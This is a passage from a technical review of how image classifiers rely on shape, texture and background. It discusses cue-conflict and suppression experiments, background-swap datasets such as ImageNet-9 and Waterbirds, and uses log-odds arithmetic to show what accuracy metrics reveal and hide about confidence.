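The network now appears to be 80% confident that the picture shows an elephant, although it gave that label only 4%. If there were 16 permitted categories that held 10% between them, the same elephant would get 40%. The log-odds of "elephant" over "cat" are log(4), or 1.39, in every case, because rescaling multiplies both probabilities by the same number. Restricting the list therefore preserves how two labels compare, but not how confident the network was in either.

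For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's confidence in "Indian elephant" would also rise, from 63.9% to above 99%, if the only permitted answers were "Indian elephant" and the cat labels.

The result also depends on how a researcher combines labels into categories. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the original procedure averages the probabilities of the labels in each category, which penalises categories with many labels. ImageNet has labels for more than a hundred breeds of dog but only two for elephants. If three breeds get 20% each and "Indian elephant" gets 30%, adding the probabilities favours "dog", but averaging gives "dog" less than 0.6% and "elephant" 15%. With 100 breeds, switching from adding to averaging moves the log-odds by log(100/2), or 3.9, in favour of "elephant", although the network's output is identical. The averages also don't add up to 1, so they can't be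 read as probabilities.

### Testing shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues also object that many of the style-transfer images are hard to recognise. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each image. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

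Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, puts one cue in each picture instead of two. It has 20 categories with 300 images each. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and appear as white contours on black. To make these, the researchers isolate the object, blur away its surface pattern and trace the remaining edges. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs, and the researchers cut patches from inside the object and rearrange them so that no outline survives. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Convolutional networks, choosing from all 1,000 labels, recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

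The researchers measure a network's sensitivity to a cue, either shape or texture, by how highly it ranks the correct label for that cue. Each image scores 1 divided by the label's rank, so second place earns 1/2, and the sensitivity is the average score over all images. Networks with the same shape bias can have different sensitivities. A network that correctly names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, as does one that names 80% and 20%, but their sensitivities would be very different.

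An ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. A version trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input scored lower on both (0.43 and 0.51). On the style-transfer images, this training raises shape bias more than methods designed to promote shape do. The adversarially trained network may therefore look more shape-driven than the ordinary one even though it is worse at recognising shapes.

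The near-tie for ResNet-50 doesn't show that the two cues would balance in a conflict, because no image in the set puts them in conflict. The near-tie also depends on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, the shape-promoting training methods no longer had a statistically significant effect. Like shape bias, the rank doesn't measure confidence, because the top label gets a value of 1 whether its probability is 5% or 99%.

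### Removing one feature at a time

A network can prefer a cue when cues conflict without relying on it in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues, who distinguish preference from reliance in this way, measure reliance by suppressing a single feature and recording how much accuracy remains.

They chose 50 images for each of the 16 categories from the original test, 800 in all. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

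| Share of original accuracy kept | People | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Without global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Without local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Without colour | 99.9% | 92% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard network relies mostly on local shape. The result depends on training, since the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy after a modern training procedure. It also depends on the subject matter. Networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, which often distinguishes a field from a residential area, and several trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

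The two-cue model shows how a network can rely more on shape and still classify a conflict image by its texture. Suppose that in an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape adds 4 to the log-odds of "cat" over "elephant" and fur adds 2. Removing the fur lowers the log-odds by 2 and removing the shape lowers them by 4, so the network relies more on shape. If elephant skin then replaces the fur, fills the frame and contributes −6, the log-odds fall to 4 − 6 = −2, and the network classifies the image as "elephant" with 88.1% confidence. The result changes because the conflict image contains much more texture than the photograph, while the network's weights stay the same.

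Shuffling also adds straight edges wherever two pieces meet. As a control, the researchers drew only those edges onto unshuffled images. With an 8 by 8 grid, ResNet-50's score was 0.54 with the edges alone and 0.07 with full shuffling. So the edges alone lower the score considerably, but full shuffling lowers it much more.

The two treatments also differ in strength, which is a harder problem. By the researchers' image measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more information.

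### Matching the amount of damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, published in July, try to put both treatments on one scale. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features based on patterns at different scales and positions. They then measure how far apart the 16 categories lie in those features compared with the spread inside each category. If J is that ratio, their index of damage is:

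damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

For example, if blurring reduces the ratio from 2 to 1, the damage is 0.5. The researchers varied the strength of each treatment and compared each network's accuracy under texture suppression and shape suppression at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under texture suppression, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

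Jiang and colleagues also changed the treatments, and the new treatments alone could account for much of the reversal. They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which softens edges along with fine detail. They disrupted shape with a smooth warp, which bends contours but doesn't cut them as shuffling does. At one representative setting of each, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Four of the five networks did worse under blur than under warping, and EfficientNet did slightly better.

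Jiang and colleagues correct Burgert and colleagues on method, since a larger loss of accuracy doesn't by itself show greater reliance on a feature. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the treatments, networks, images and features they used, and their results don't establish that convolutional networks generally rely more on texture. Applying the same damage index to the bilateral filter and the shuffled grid would show whether matching alone changes the ranking.

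### What the original test still measures

As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, cue-conflict images show which cue determines the answer when both are present. Suppression can't show this, because it never gives the two cues different labels. An unfamiliar object can't explain an answer that matches the texture, since all four networks had recognised the source photographs.

The area of the texture also doesn't fully explain the gap between networks and people. On the same images, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, and the ResNet-50 retrained on painted photographs reached 81%. But the human figure may be too high. Burgert and colleagues point out that participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape. And if people can name only 42% of the textures, they may often have chosen the shape because it was the only thing they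 recognised.

When the texture was confined to the object on a white background, the ordinary ResNet-50 in Wolff and Wolff's experiment still gave the texture answer for about 22% of the images, though much less often than when the texture filled the frame.

### What can be said about confidence

Of the experiments that followed the original test, only the one by Burgert and colleagues used a probability in its scoring. They added up the probabilities of all the labels in a category and counted an answer as correct only if the total exceeded 0.5. They also reported results without the threshold, where the most probable answer counts regardless of its probability. The difference between the two sets of results gives some indication of how confident the correct answers were.

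For ResNet-50 on images with shuffled local shape, the score was 36.1% without the threshold and 27.6% with it, so at least 24% of the correct answers had a probability of 0.5 or less. On the original images, the scores were 96.2% and 95.4%. Losing local shape therefore made the network less confident even on many images it still classified correctly. The published scores don't show how confident it was when it was wrong.

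The selection of images could also hide large changes. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Such a photograph can lose several units of log-odds when its texture is removed and still pass the threshold easily. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the researchers did not select for confidence, a ResNet-50 kept 24% of its accuracy without local shape and 62% without texture, compared with 80% without texture on the selected images. Local shape still matters more than texture, but texture matters more than the selected images suggest. The larger set of labels may account for part of the difference.

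For the cat with elephant skin, the number of other labels the researcher permits affects the 63.9% probability of "Indian elephant", but not the log-odds of at least 5.5 in its favour over any cat label. Both figures apply only to an image covered in elephant skin from edge to edge. Wolff and Wolff faded the background to white in steps but counted only the classifiers' answers. A researcher would need to record the log-odds at each step to find out how much of the 5.5 comes from the background.

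## Objects pasted onto other backgrounds in ImageNet

A researcher can swap a photograph's background without altering the object's own pixels, whereas changing the object's texture also changes the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped backgrounds in thousands of ImageNet photographs in *Noise or Signal*. They counted how many answers changed and recorded accuracy, but not probabilities.

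### How ImageNet-9 is built

Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups several hundred ImageNet labels into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. Each image has one bounding box, a rectangle that an annotator drew around the object, and the GrabCut algorithm finds the object's outline. The researchers checked the test images by hand and discarded those where the cut-out had missed the object or kept much of its surroundings.

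To make a background without an object, the researchers took the largest strip of the picture outside the object's bounding box and tiled it over the object. They avoided inpainting, in which a neural network fills in the missing part, because the network might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect.

The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on the original images and on seven altered versions. The model was trained on a larger set of ordinary photographs of the same nine classes. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

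| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | cut out and pasted | from a random image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | cut out | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out and pasted | from a random image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | cut out and pasted | from a random image of the next class on the list | 71.2% |
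| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-T | covered with background tiles | unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | covered with a black rectangle | unchanged | 34.0% |

The two-cue model predicts the order of the middle rows. A matching background adds evidence for the true label, a black one adds little, and a mismatched one adds evidence against it. But black backgrounds are unusual in photographs, so part of the drop in accuracy on Only-FG may occur because the images look unfamiliar to the classifier.

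### The background gap

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on backgrounds with a single subtraction:

background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

For the ResNet-50 in the table, accuracy is 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random-class backgrounds, a gap of 14.3 percentage points. The gap between the original photographs and the random-class images is larger, at 20.7 points, but some of it could come from cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background around the object. The same-class images have the same kinds of flaw, and accuracy on them was 6.4 points lower than on the originals even though the background still suited the object. Comparing the two sets of pasted images leaves that loss out.

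The correction isn't perfect. A poor cut-out can remove part of the object, which leaves less of it to recognize and gives any background more influence. The gap is also slightly smaller than the true effect of a mismatched background, because a randomly chosen background comes from the object's own class about one time in nine. In Mixed-Next, the background always comes from a different class, and the ResNet-50 scored 18.7 points lower than it did with same-class backgrounds.

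Networks trained on the nine broad classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points, while networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points. The ImageNet-trained networks were also less accurate on tiled backgrounds alone, scoring 12% to 21%, compared with 42% to 46% for the nine-class networks. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images had no noticeable effect. Among the ImageNet-trained networks, the more accurate ones tended to recognise more backgrounds but lose less accuracy when the background was wrong.

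The gap in accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds depends heavily on how well backgrounds predict labels in the training images. A ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-9 photographs had a gap of 20.2 points. The gap vanished for a ResNet-50 trained on images with random-class backgrounds, which scored 71.3% on same-class backgrounds and 71.5% on random ones. However, this network scored only 73.2% on ordinary photographs, compared with 86.0% for the network trained on them. Some of that loss comes from ignoring useful context, and some may come from training only on pasted images.

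### Why the gap doesn't measure confidence

A gap of 14.3 points means that, for every 1,000 images, the network gave about 143 fewer correct answers on random-class backgrounds than on same-class ones. The gap is the same whether the network is barely or highly confident in its wrong answers. Suppose that only two labels compete for each of those 143 images. If changing the background from same-class to random-class moves the log-odds of the true label from +0.1 to −0.1, the network is wrong with 52.5% confidence. If the change moves them from +5 to −5, it is wrong with 99.3% confidence.

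When there are more labels, a wrong one can rank first with an even lower probability. The top label's probability can be only slightly above 11.1% with nine labels, and only slightly above 0.1% with ImageNet's 1,000. The gap also doesn't measure any loss of confidence that leaves the answer correct.

The gap also doesn't show which wrong label the network chose. The network might label a dog on a background from a bird photo "carnivore", which would count as an error even though the label didn't come from the background.

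### Searching for the worst background

In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues counted only errors in which the classifier chose the background's class. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that caused such an error. The most misleading insect background made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects. For 66.6% of non-insect objects, at least one insect background caused this error.

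The 87.5% figure is a worst case over many backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to how often a typical background changes the classifier's answer. If each of 1,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.2% chance of changing the answer, at least one would change it for 86.5% of objects.

In ordinary photographs, backgrounds help classifiers far more often than they mislead them. For the network trained on the original ImageNet-9 images, the real background seemed to cause an error in only about 3% of test photographs. In about 35%, the network was right on the full photograph but wrong when the object was pasted onto a background from a random class. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these images require their backgrounds to be classified correctly. That probably overstates the need, because the substitute background can also mislead the network. The same network classified 63.2% of the objects correctly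 on black backgrounds but only 53.6% on random-class backgrounds.

### Smaller objects

If a network averages evidence over positions, shrinking the object should make the background more influential. Suppose a cow filling a quarter of the frame contributes +8 to the log-odds of its label and the background contributes −3. The sum is +5, and the network predicts "cow" with 99.3% confidence. The same cow filling a sixteenth of the frame would contribute only +2. If the background's contribution stays at −3, the sum is −1 and the network is wrong with 73.1% confidence.

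Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied size, position and background together. They cut out the contents of each object's bounding box, resized them to three sizes, and placed them in the centre or the top right corner of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The background was either the object's own, with the object inpainted away, or a random one. These are the accuracies of a standard ResNet-50 for objects in the centre:

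| Object size in pixels | Share of the image | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 points |
| 84 × 84 | 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 28.0 points |
| 56 × 56 | 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 29.9 points |

Random backgrounds reduced the network's correct answers by 29% for the largest objects and 77% for the smallest. Accuracy also fell when objects were shrunk on their own backgrounds, probably because shrinking removes detail. Position mattered less. Moving the object to the corner lowered this network's accuracy by at most about six percentage points, and made no difference for the largest objects on random backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained with more varied versions of its images was more sensitive to position. Its accuracy for the smallest objects on random backgrounds was 13.2% in the centre and 4.5% in the corner.

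A vision transformer pretrained on captioned images showed the same pattern. This newer kind of model divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them through self-attention. On random backgrounds, the model's accuracy fell from 46.4% for the largest centred objects to 7.2% for the smallest. The cut-outs were rectangular and included some of the original background, so a clean swap could have a larger effect. The group results only measure accuracy, so the jump to 73.1% confidence in the cow example remains untested.

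### When accuracy falls for other reasons

A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean the background caused the errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined this in CLIP, a family of models that compare an image with a short text for each label and choose the closest match. Its dataset, COVAR, starts with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model places each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, producing 33,000 images. Further edits change the size, viewpoint, position or orientation and bring the total to 396,000.

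The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, by 23.8 percentage points on average. Accuracy hardly changed for a few classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. To find the cause of the errors, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches of each image, hid one group at a time from the model, and recorded how much the image's match with the predicted label weakened. They called an error background-driven if the patches with the largest effect lay mainly outside the object.

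| Version of the images | Accuracy of ViT-B/16 | Share of errors driven by the background |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New background, upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% |
| New background, different viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New background, smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, but only shrinking the object substantially increased the background's share of the errors. In the remaining errors, the model often confused similar-looking classes. Larger and more recent models followed the same pattern. In the most accurate of the 18 tested, the background's share rose from 15.9% to 30.4% when the object shrank.

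The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* includes an image of an African elephant on a railway track. The model recognised the elephant at its original size but predicted "freight car" after the researchers extended the scene around it. For all images set on railway tracks, "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car" were among the most frequent predictions, although the last two are not among the 33 classes.

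The shares depend on how well the hiding method finds the patches that matter, and hiding patches can itself disturb a model. Agarwal and colleagues used changes in the match score to locate the source of each error. They report accuracy and error types, but not the probability of "freight car" or any other wrong label.

### Noise on the object or the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, recorded the networks' probabilities. Instead of swapping backgrounds, they added random noise either to the object or to everything around it and compared how much each harmed classification. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and paid annotators outlined the objects. They gave each network a new final layer for these classes, and every network then classified more than 90% of the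 clean test images correctly.

In the two-cue model, adding noise to the grass weakens the background's evidence for "cow", perhaps from +3 towards 0, whereas replacing the grass with sand could change that evidence to −3. A network could therefore classify an object correctly against a noisy background and still misclassify it against a misleading one.

The researchers' score for a whole network uses accuracy. If B is the accuracy with noise on the background, F the accuracy with noise on the object, and M the average of the two, then

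relative foreground sensitivity = (B − F) / (2 × the smaller of M and 1 − M)

A network that scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object has M = 80% and a sensitivity of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Positive values mean that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

For individual images, the score uses the probability of the true label instead of accuracy. Suppose the true label gets 99.9% with a noisy background and 99% with a noisy object. The difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but the score is 0.82, because the denominator is small when M is close to 1. With probabilities of 90% and 50%, the score is 0.67. The log-odds differ by about 2.3 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, so the score partly corrects for the compression of probabilities near 100%.

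On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background. But in many photographs of ships, the probability of "ship" fell more when the noise covered the background than when it covered the ship, and this happened in networks of different designs. Maps of the regions that most influenced the networks highlighted water and coasts. So for some classes and images, the probability of the right answer depends more on the background than on the object.

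ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes were the least sensitive to the object relative to the background. As the noise became stronger, this relative sensitivity rose in transformers but stayed roughly the same in ResNets.

These probabilities still don't measure confidence in a wrong answer. If noise lowers "ship" to 5%, the other 95% could all go to "plane" or be spread almost evenly over nine labels, at about 10% each. Moayeri and colleagues published distributions of their score and a few hand-picked probabilities, but no average confidence for the errors.

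### From near backgrounds to distant ones

ImageNet-9 classes a background as either matching or not matching, but some mismatches are milder than others. A field from a partridge photograph suits a hen better than a coral reef does. Bersch, Tran and Roig built the ImageNet-OOC1k dataset to measure the effect of mismatch by degrees (*How Far Is Too Far?*, 2026). They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs by inpainting, with a person checking each result, and collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted up to four objects from every class onto each of 260 backgrounds, producing 953,862 images.

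They derive the distance between two classes from the final layer of a classifier. This layer has a row of weights for each label. To get a label's logit, the network multiplies the features it has extracted from the image by the weights in that label's row and adds up the results. Labels with similar rows therefore tend to score high on the same images. The distance is

distance between two labels = 1 − cosine of the angle between their rows

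The rows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, so their distance is 0.04. The rows (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their distance is 1. Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances for ten ImageNet classifiers. They subtracted each classifier's average distance, divided by its standard deviation, and averaged the results. For each background, they then ranked the classes from nearest to farthest by their distance from the original object's class.

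All 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, transformers and a CLIP model, did worse as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 farthest ranks than for the 25 nearest, an average drop of 14.5 points. The right label also dropped out of the top five more often, so the background affected more than the choice between two close candidates. The experiment recorded the predicted labels but not the models' confidence in them.

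Flaws in the pasting explain little of the decline. Objects were about the same size and in similar positions at every distance, and a measure of how sharply their edges stood out made almost no difference to the result. The difficulty of individual objects mattered more. When the researchers adjusted for size, position, and the difficulty of each cut-out and background, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. About a third of the original decline therefore seems to reflect which objects end up far from which backgrounds.

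The decline is also an average over very different backgrounds. For each of the 260, the researchers calculated the correlation between distance and accuracy, averaged over five models:

| Correlation between distance and accuracy | Number of backgrounds |
|---|---|
| −0.5 or below | 129 |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | 55 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 51 |
| Above 0.5 | 25 |

On 76 backgrounds, or 29%, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Human-related scenes were more common among these, while natural scenes dominated the group with the steepest declines. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about which objects belong in them, but they did not test this. Another untested possibility is that a nearby background sometimes supports the wrong labels that the object most resembles. For example, a hen already looks somewhat like a partridge, so a background that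 favours "partridge" could cause more errors than one that favours "television".

Models could sometimes identify the missing object's class from the background alone. Six representative models did so for 13.3% of empty backgrounds on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing one, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the true labels. The object still mattered much more. When models saw only the object on a plain or noisy background, their accuracy was only 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs.

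### Is the decline built into the distance?

The distances come from the weights of ten classifiers, eight of which were also among the 35 models tested, so the experiment could be circular. But the decline also occurred in other models. It averaged 15.4 points for the eight, 17.2 for six related models, and 13.3 for 21 models from other families.

Bersch and colleagues also compared how far each of the eight classifiers declined on distances from its own weights and on distances from other classifiers' weights. For seven, the average difference was 0.3 points. ResNet-101 was the exception, falling 24.3 points on its own distances and 10.9 on the others. Its distances also produced unusually steep declines in the other 34 models, averaging 20.5 points, so the steepness seems to come from that set of distances rather than from a special match with ResNet-101.

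A more independent check used three networks pretrained on unlabeled images, with only a new final layer trained on each. The combined distances from these layers gave an average decline of 12.0 points.

Other definitions of distance gave different results. When the researchers measured distance by how much example pictures of two classes resembled each other, accuracy fell and then rose to about two points above its starting level. Accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve when they counted the steps between two classes in WordNet. When they used distances between the labels' names, as represented by CLIP's text model, accuracy fell and then recovered in most models.

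The term "semantic distance" is therefore broader than what it measures, which is how differently a trained classifier scores two labels. The additive model suggests why accuracy falls as this distance grows. If a background's features point in the same direction as the weights for its own class, they also raise the logit of any label with similar weights. A background from a nearby class thus raises the logit of the object's label somewhat, while one from a distant class does not. The checks rule out a quirk of particular models, but this definition would lead us to expect some decline. It is unknown whether the distances match people's sense of what belongs together.

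### Objects found but lost

An error on a distant background could mean that the network failed to detect the object, or that it detected it but had stronger evidence for another label. Bersch and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet that divides an image into 196 patches. The network gathers information from the patches in an additional unit, the CLS token, and its final layer calculates the logits from that token. The researchers also applied this layer to each patch to see which label the patch would produce by itself.

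They analysed 75,000 of the pasted images, of which the network classified 57.2% correctly. They call an error "found-but-lost" if at least 20 patches produced the object's correct label. These errors made up 14.1% of all images, or about a third of the network's mistakes. They call the other two thirds "no detection", meaning that fewer than 20 patches produced the correct label.

On average, about 54 patches produced the right label in found-but-lost errors, compared with 142 in the clearest correct answers and 3.5 in no-detection errors. The right label was among the network's top five in 98.7% of found-but-lost errors, and its median rank was second. So evidence from the object did contribute to the final scores, but another label had a higher total.

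ViT-RelPos-B/16 has no CLS token. It averages information from all its patches, so its final logits are the average of the patch logits. Found-but-lost answers made up 14.9% of its total. As an example, suppose that 54 patches favour "hen" over "television" by 3 units each, and the other 142 favour "television" by 1.5 units. The average is (162 − 213)/196, or −0.26, so the network answers "television". If there are no other labels, its confidence is only 56.5%, because the hen patches pull the average towards "hen".

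The number of patches only roughly indicates the amount of evidence. The objects covered about 10% of the image, or roughly 20 patches, so many of the 54 patches must have been on the background and picked up information about the object through self-attention.

Outvoted objects also don't account for most of the decline with distance. Found-but-lost errors became only modestly more common, and most of the additional errors were no-detection cases. In no-detection cases, the right label's median rank was still ninth out of 1,000, so the network had probably extracted some evidence from many of these objects. A count below 20 shows that the evidence had not spread across the patches, but it doesn't show that there was none.

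### How narrow were the errors?

Rank alone doesn't show that the found-but-lost errors were near misses. Bersch and colleagues call them that because the right label usually ranked close behind the top label, but a label can rank second with a probability of only 0.1% when the top label has 99.8%.

The attempt to correct the errors gives better evidence because it used the logits. A simple rule replaced the network's answer with the runner-up if the patches supporting the runner-up formed a tighter cluster, the two logits differed by less than 1.0, and the two labels were far apart on the distance scale. A compact object surrounded by a scattered background would fit this description.

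The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but spoiled 456 correct answers, raising overall accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. But the researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same 75,000 images, so the gain on new images could be smaller. When they applied the rule unchanged to four other transformers, accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 1.9 points. In the smallest of these, the rule spoiled more correct answers than it recovered found-but-lost errors, and accuracy rose only because it also corrected other errors. The researchers present the rule as a diagnostic test, not a method for practical use.

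The rule applies only when the top two logits differ by less than 1.0, so the network's confidence was below 73.1% in every error the rule corrected. Those 4,705 errors are about 15% of the roughly 32,100 that the network made. A looser version, which allowed a difference of up to 1.5 and ignored the distance between the labels, corrected 6,434 errors, or 20%, all with confidence below 81.8%.

These are minimum figures, since an error could be just as narrow even if the right label wasn't the runner-up or no tight cluster of patches caused it. ViT-B/16 therefore made at least a fifth of its errors on the pasted images with less than 82% confidence. It could have made the other four fifths by similarly narrow margins or with nearly full confidence.

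## Waterbirds and CelebA: confident errors on the groups that break the pattern

A classifier that sees only the background should base its confidence on how often each label appeared with that background in training. ImageNet doesn't label backgrounds, so the experiments in the previous section can't show this frequency. Waterbirds and CelebA can, because every image is labeled with both the right answer and the cue. Each dataset also has only two possible answers, so a classifier that is wrong gives its answer a probability of at least 50% and the true label the rest.

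### How the datasets are built

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of a standard collection of bird photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on their usual background:

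| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the minority groups, which break the usual pairing of label and background. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough minority images to measure accuracy. The researchers weight the four groups by their size in training when they report an average over the test set.

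In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to predict whether the person's hair is blond, and the cue is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, about 44% show non-blond women, 41% non-blond men and 14% blond women. Only 1,387, or just under 1%, show blond men.

These portraits are unedited, so the photos of men differ from those of women in many ways at once. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, examined the features of a network trained to predict hair colour and found that non-blond people clustered by age and by whether they had a beard. An error on a blond man could therefore come from his beard rather than from anything else about his face.

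### Predicting the bird from the background

A classifier that uses only the background and is perfectly calibrated on the Waterbirds training set would predict "landbird" with 98.4% confidence for every land background, because 3,498 of the 3,554 training images with land show landbirds. It would predict "waterbird" with 85.2% confidence for every water background, because 1,057 of the 1,241 training images with water show waterbirds.

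This classifier labels 95.0% of the training images correctly, and its average confidence is also 95.0%. But it misclassifies every bird in the minority groups, and its confidence is 98.4% for each waterbird on land. As with the cows on sand, a classifier can make confident errors like these even when it is calibrated on the training distribution. On the test set, where the background no longer predicts the type of bird, the same classifier would be right half the time with an average confidence of 91.8%.

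Land backgrounds produce more confidence than water backgrounds because the training set has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. In the two-cue model, that imbalance is a prior of 1.2 units of log-odds in favour of "landbird". Each background adds 2.9 units in favour of its usual bird. The total is 4.1 units for "landbird" on land, but only 1.7 for "waterbird" on water, because there the prior is subtracted.

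Now suppose that the classifier also uses the bird, and that every bird contributes object evidence of +3. The two-cue model should suit this dataset well, because a bird's background depended on its label and not on how the individual bird looked.

| Group | Prior | Background | Bird | Log-odds of the true label | Prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | +1.2 | +2.9 | +3 | +7.1 | "landbird", 99.9% |
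| Waterbird on water | −1.2 | +2.9 | +3 | +4.7 | "waterbird", 99.1% |
| Landbird on water | +1.2 | −2.9 | +3 | +1.3 | "landbird", 78.6% |
| Waterbird on land | −1.2 | −2.9 | +3 | −1.1 | "landbird", 75.0% |

The background is equally misleading for both minority groups, but the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. Part of the apparent reliance on the background in the last row comes from waterbirds being rare.

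### Gender and class imbalance in CelebA

The imbalance matters even more in CelebA. About 98% of the men and 76% of the women in the training set are not blond, so a calibrated classifier that used only gender would predict "non-blond" for everyone, with about 98% confidence for men and 76% for women. It would misclassify every blond person, women as well as men.

The prior favours "non-blond" by about 1.7 units of log-odds. Being a man adds about 2.1 units, and being a woman subtracts about 0.6. The evidence from the hair therefore has to outweigh nearly 4 units for a blond man, but only about 1.1 for a blond woman.

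Comparing blond men with blond women keeps the label the same, so any difference in the classifier's performance must come from gender or something correlated with it. Comparing blond men with non-blond men would mix the effect of gender with the effect of how common each label is, since a classifier that favoured the common answer would also do badly on blond men.

### How accurate are trained networks?

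Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on both datasets, starting from networks already trained on ImageNet. They measured average accuracy and the accuracy in the worst group, which is usually waterbirds on land or blond men. These are their results on new images for ordinary training and for group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest training loss:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
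|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary, many passes | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, many passes | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, many passes and a strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

After one pass through the training data, the ordinary Waterbirds network performs much like the hypothetical classifier that sees only backgrounds, which would score 95.0% on average and 0% in the worst group. After 300 passes, it has largely memorised the exceptions to the pattern. It classifies every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of new images in the worst group.

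This memorising also affects confidence. The training loss is a penalty that approaches zero only as the probability the network gives the true label approaches 100%. Here the loss fell almost to zero, so the network must have been almost certain of the right answer on most of its training images, including the exceptions. Its confidence on new images therefore need not match the calibrated 98.4% and 85.2%. Sagawa and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show how confident the network was.

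The CelebA averages allow a rough comparison of blond men with blond women. Suppose the test set has about the same mix of groups as the training set. With an average accuracy of 94.8%, the network would classify about 65% of blond women correctly even if all its errors on anyone other than blond men fell on them, compared with 41.1% of blond men. Class imbalance can't explain that gap of at least 24 percentage points, because both groups have the same label.

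### Abstaining when confidence is low

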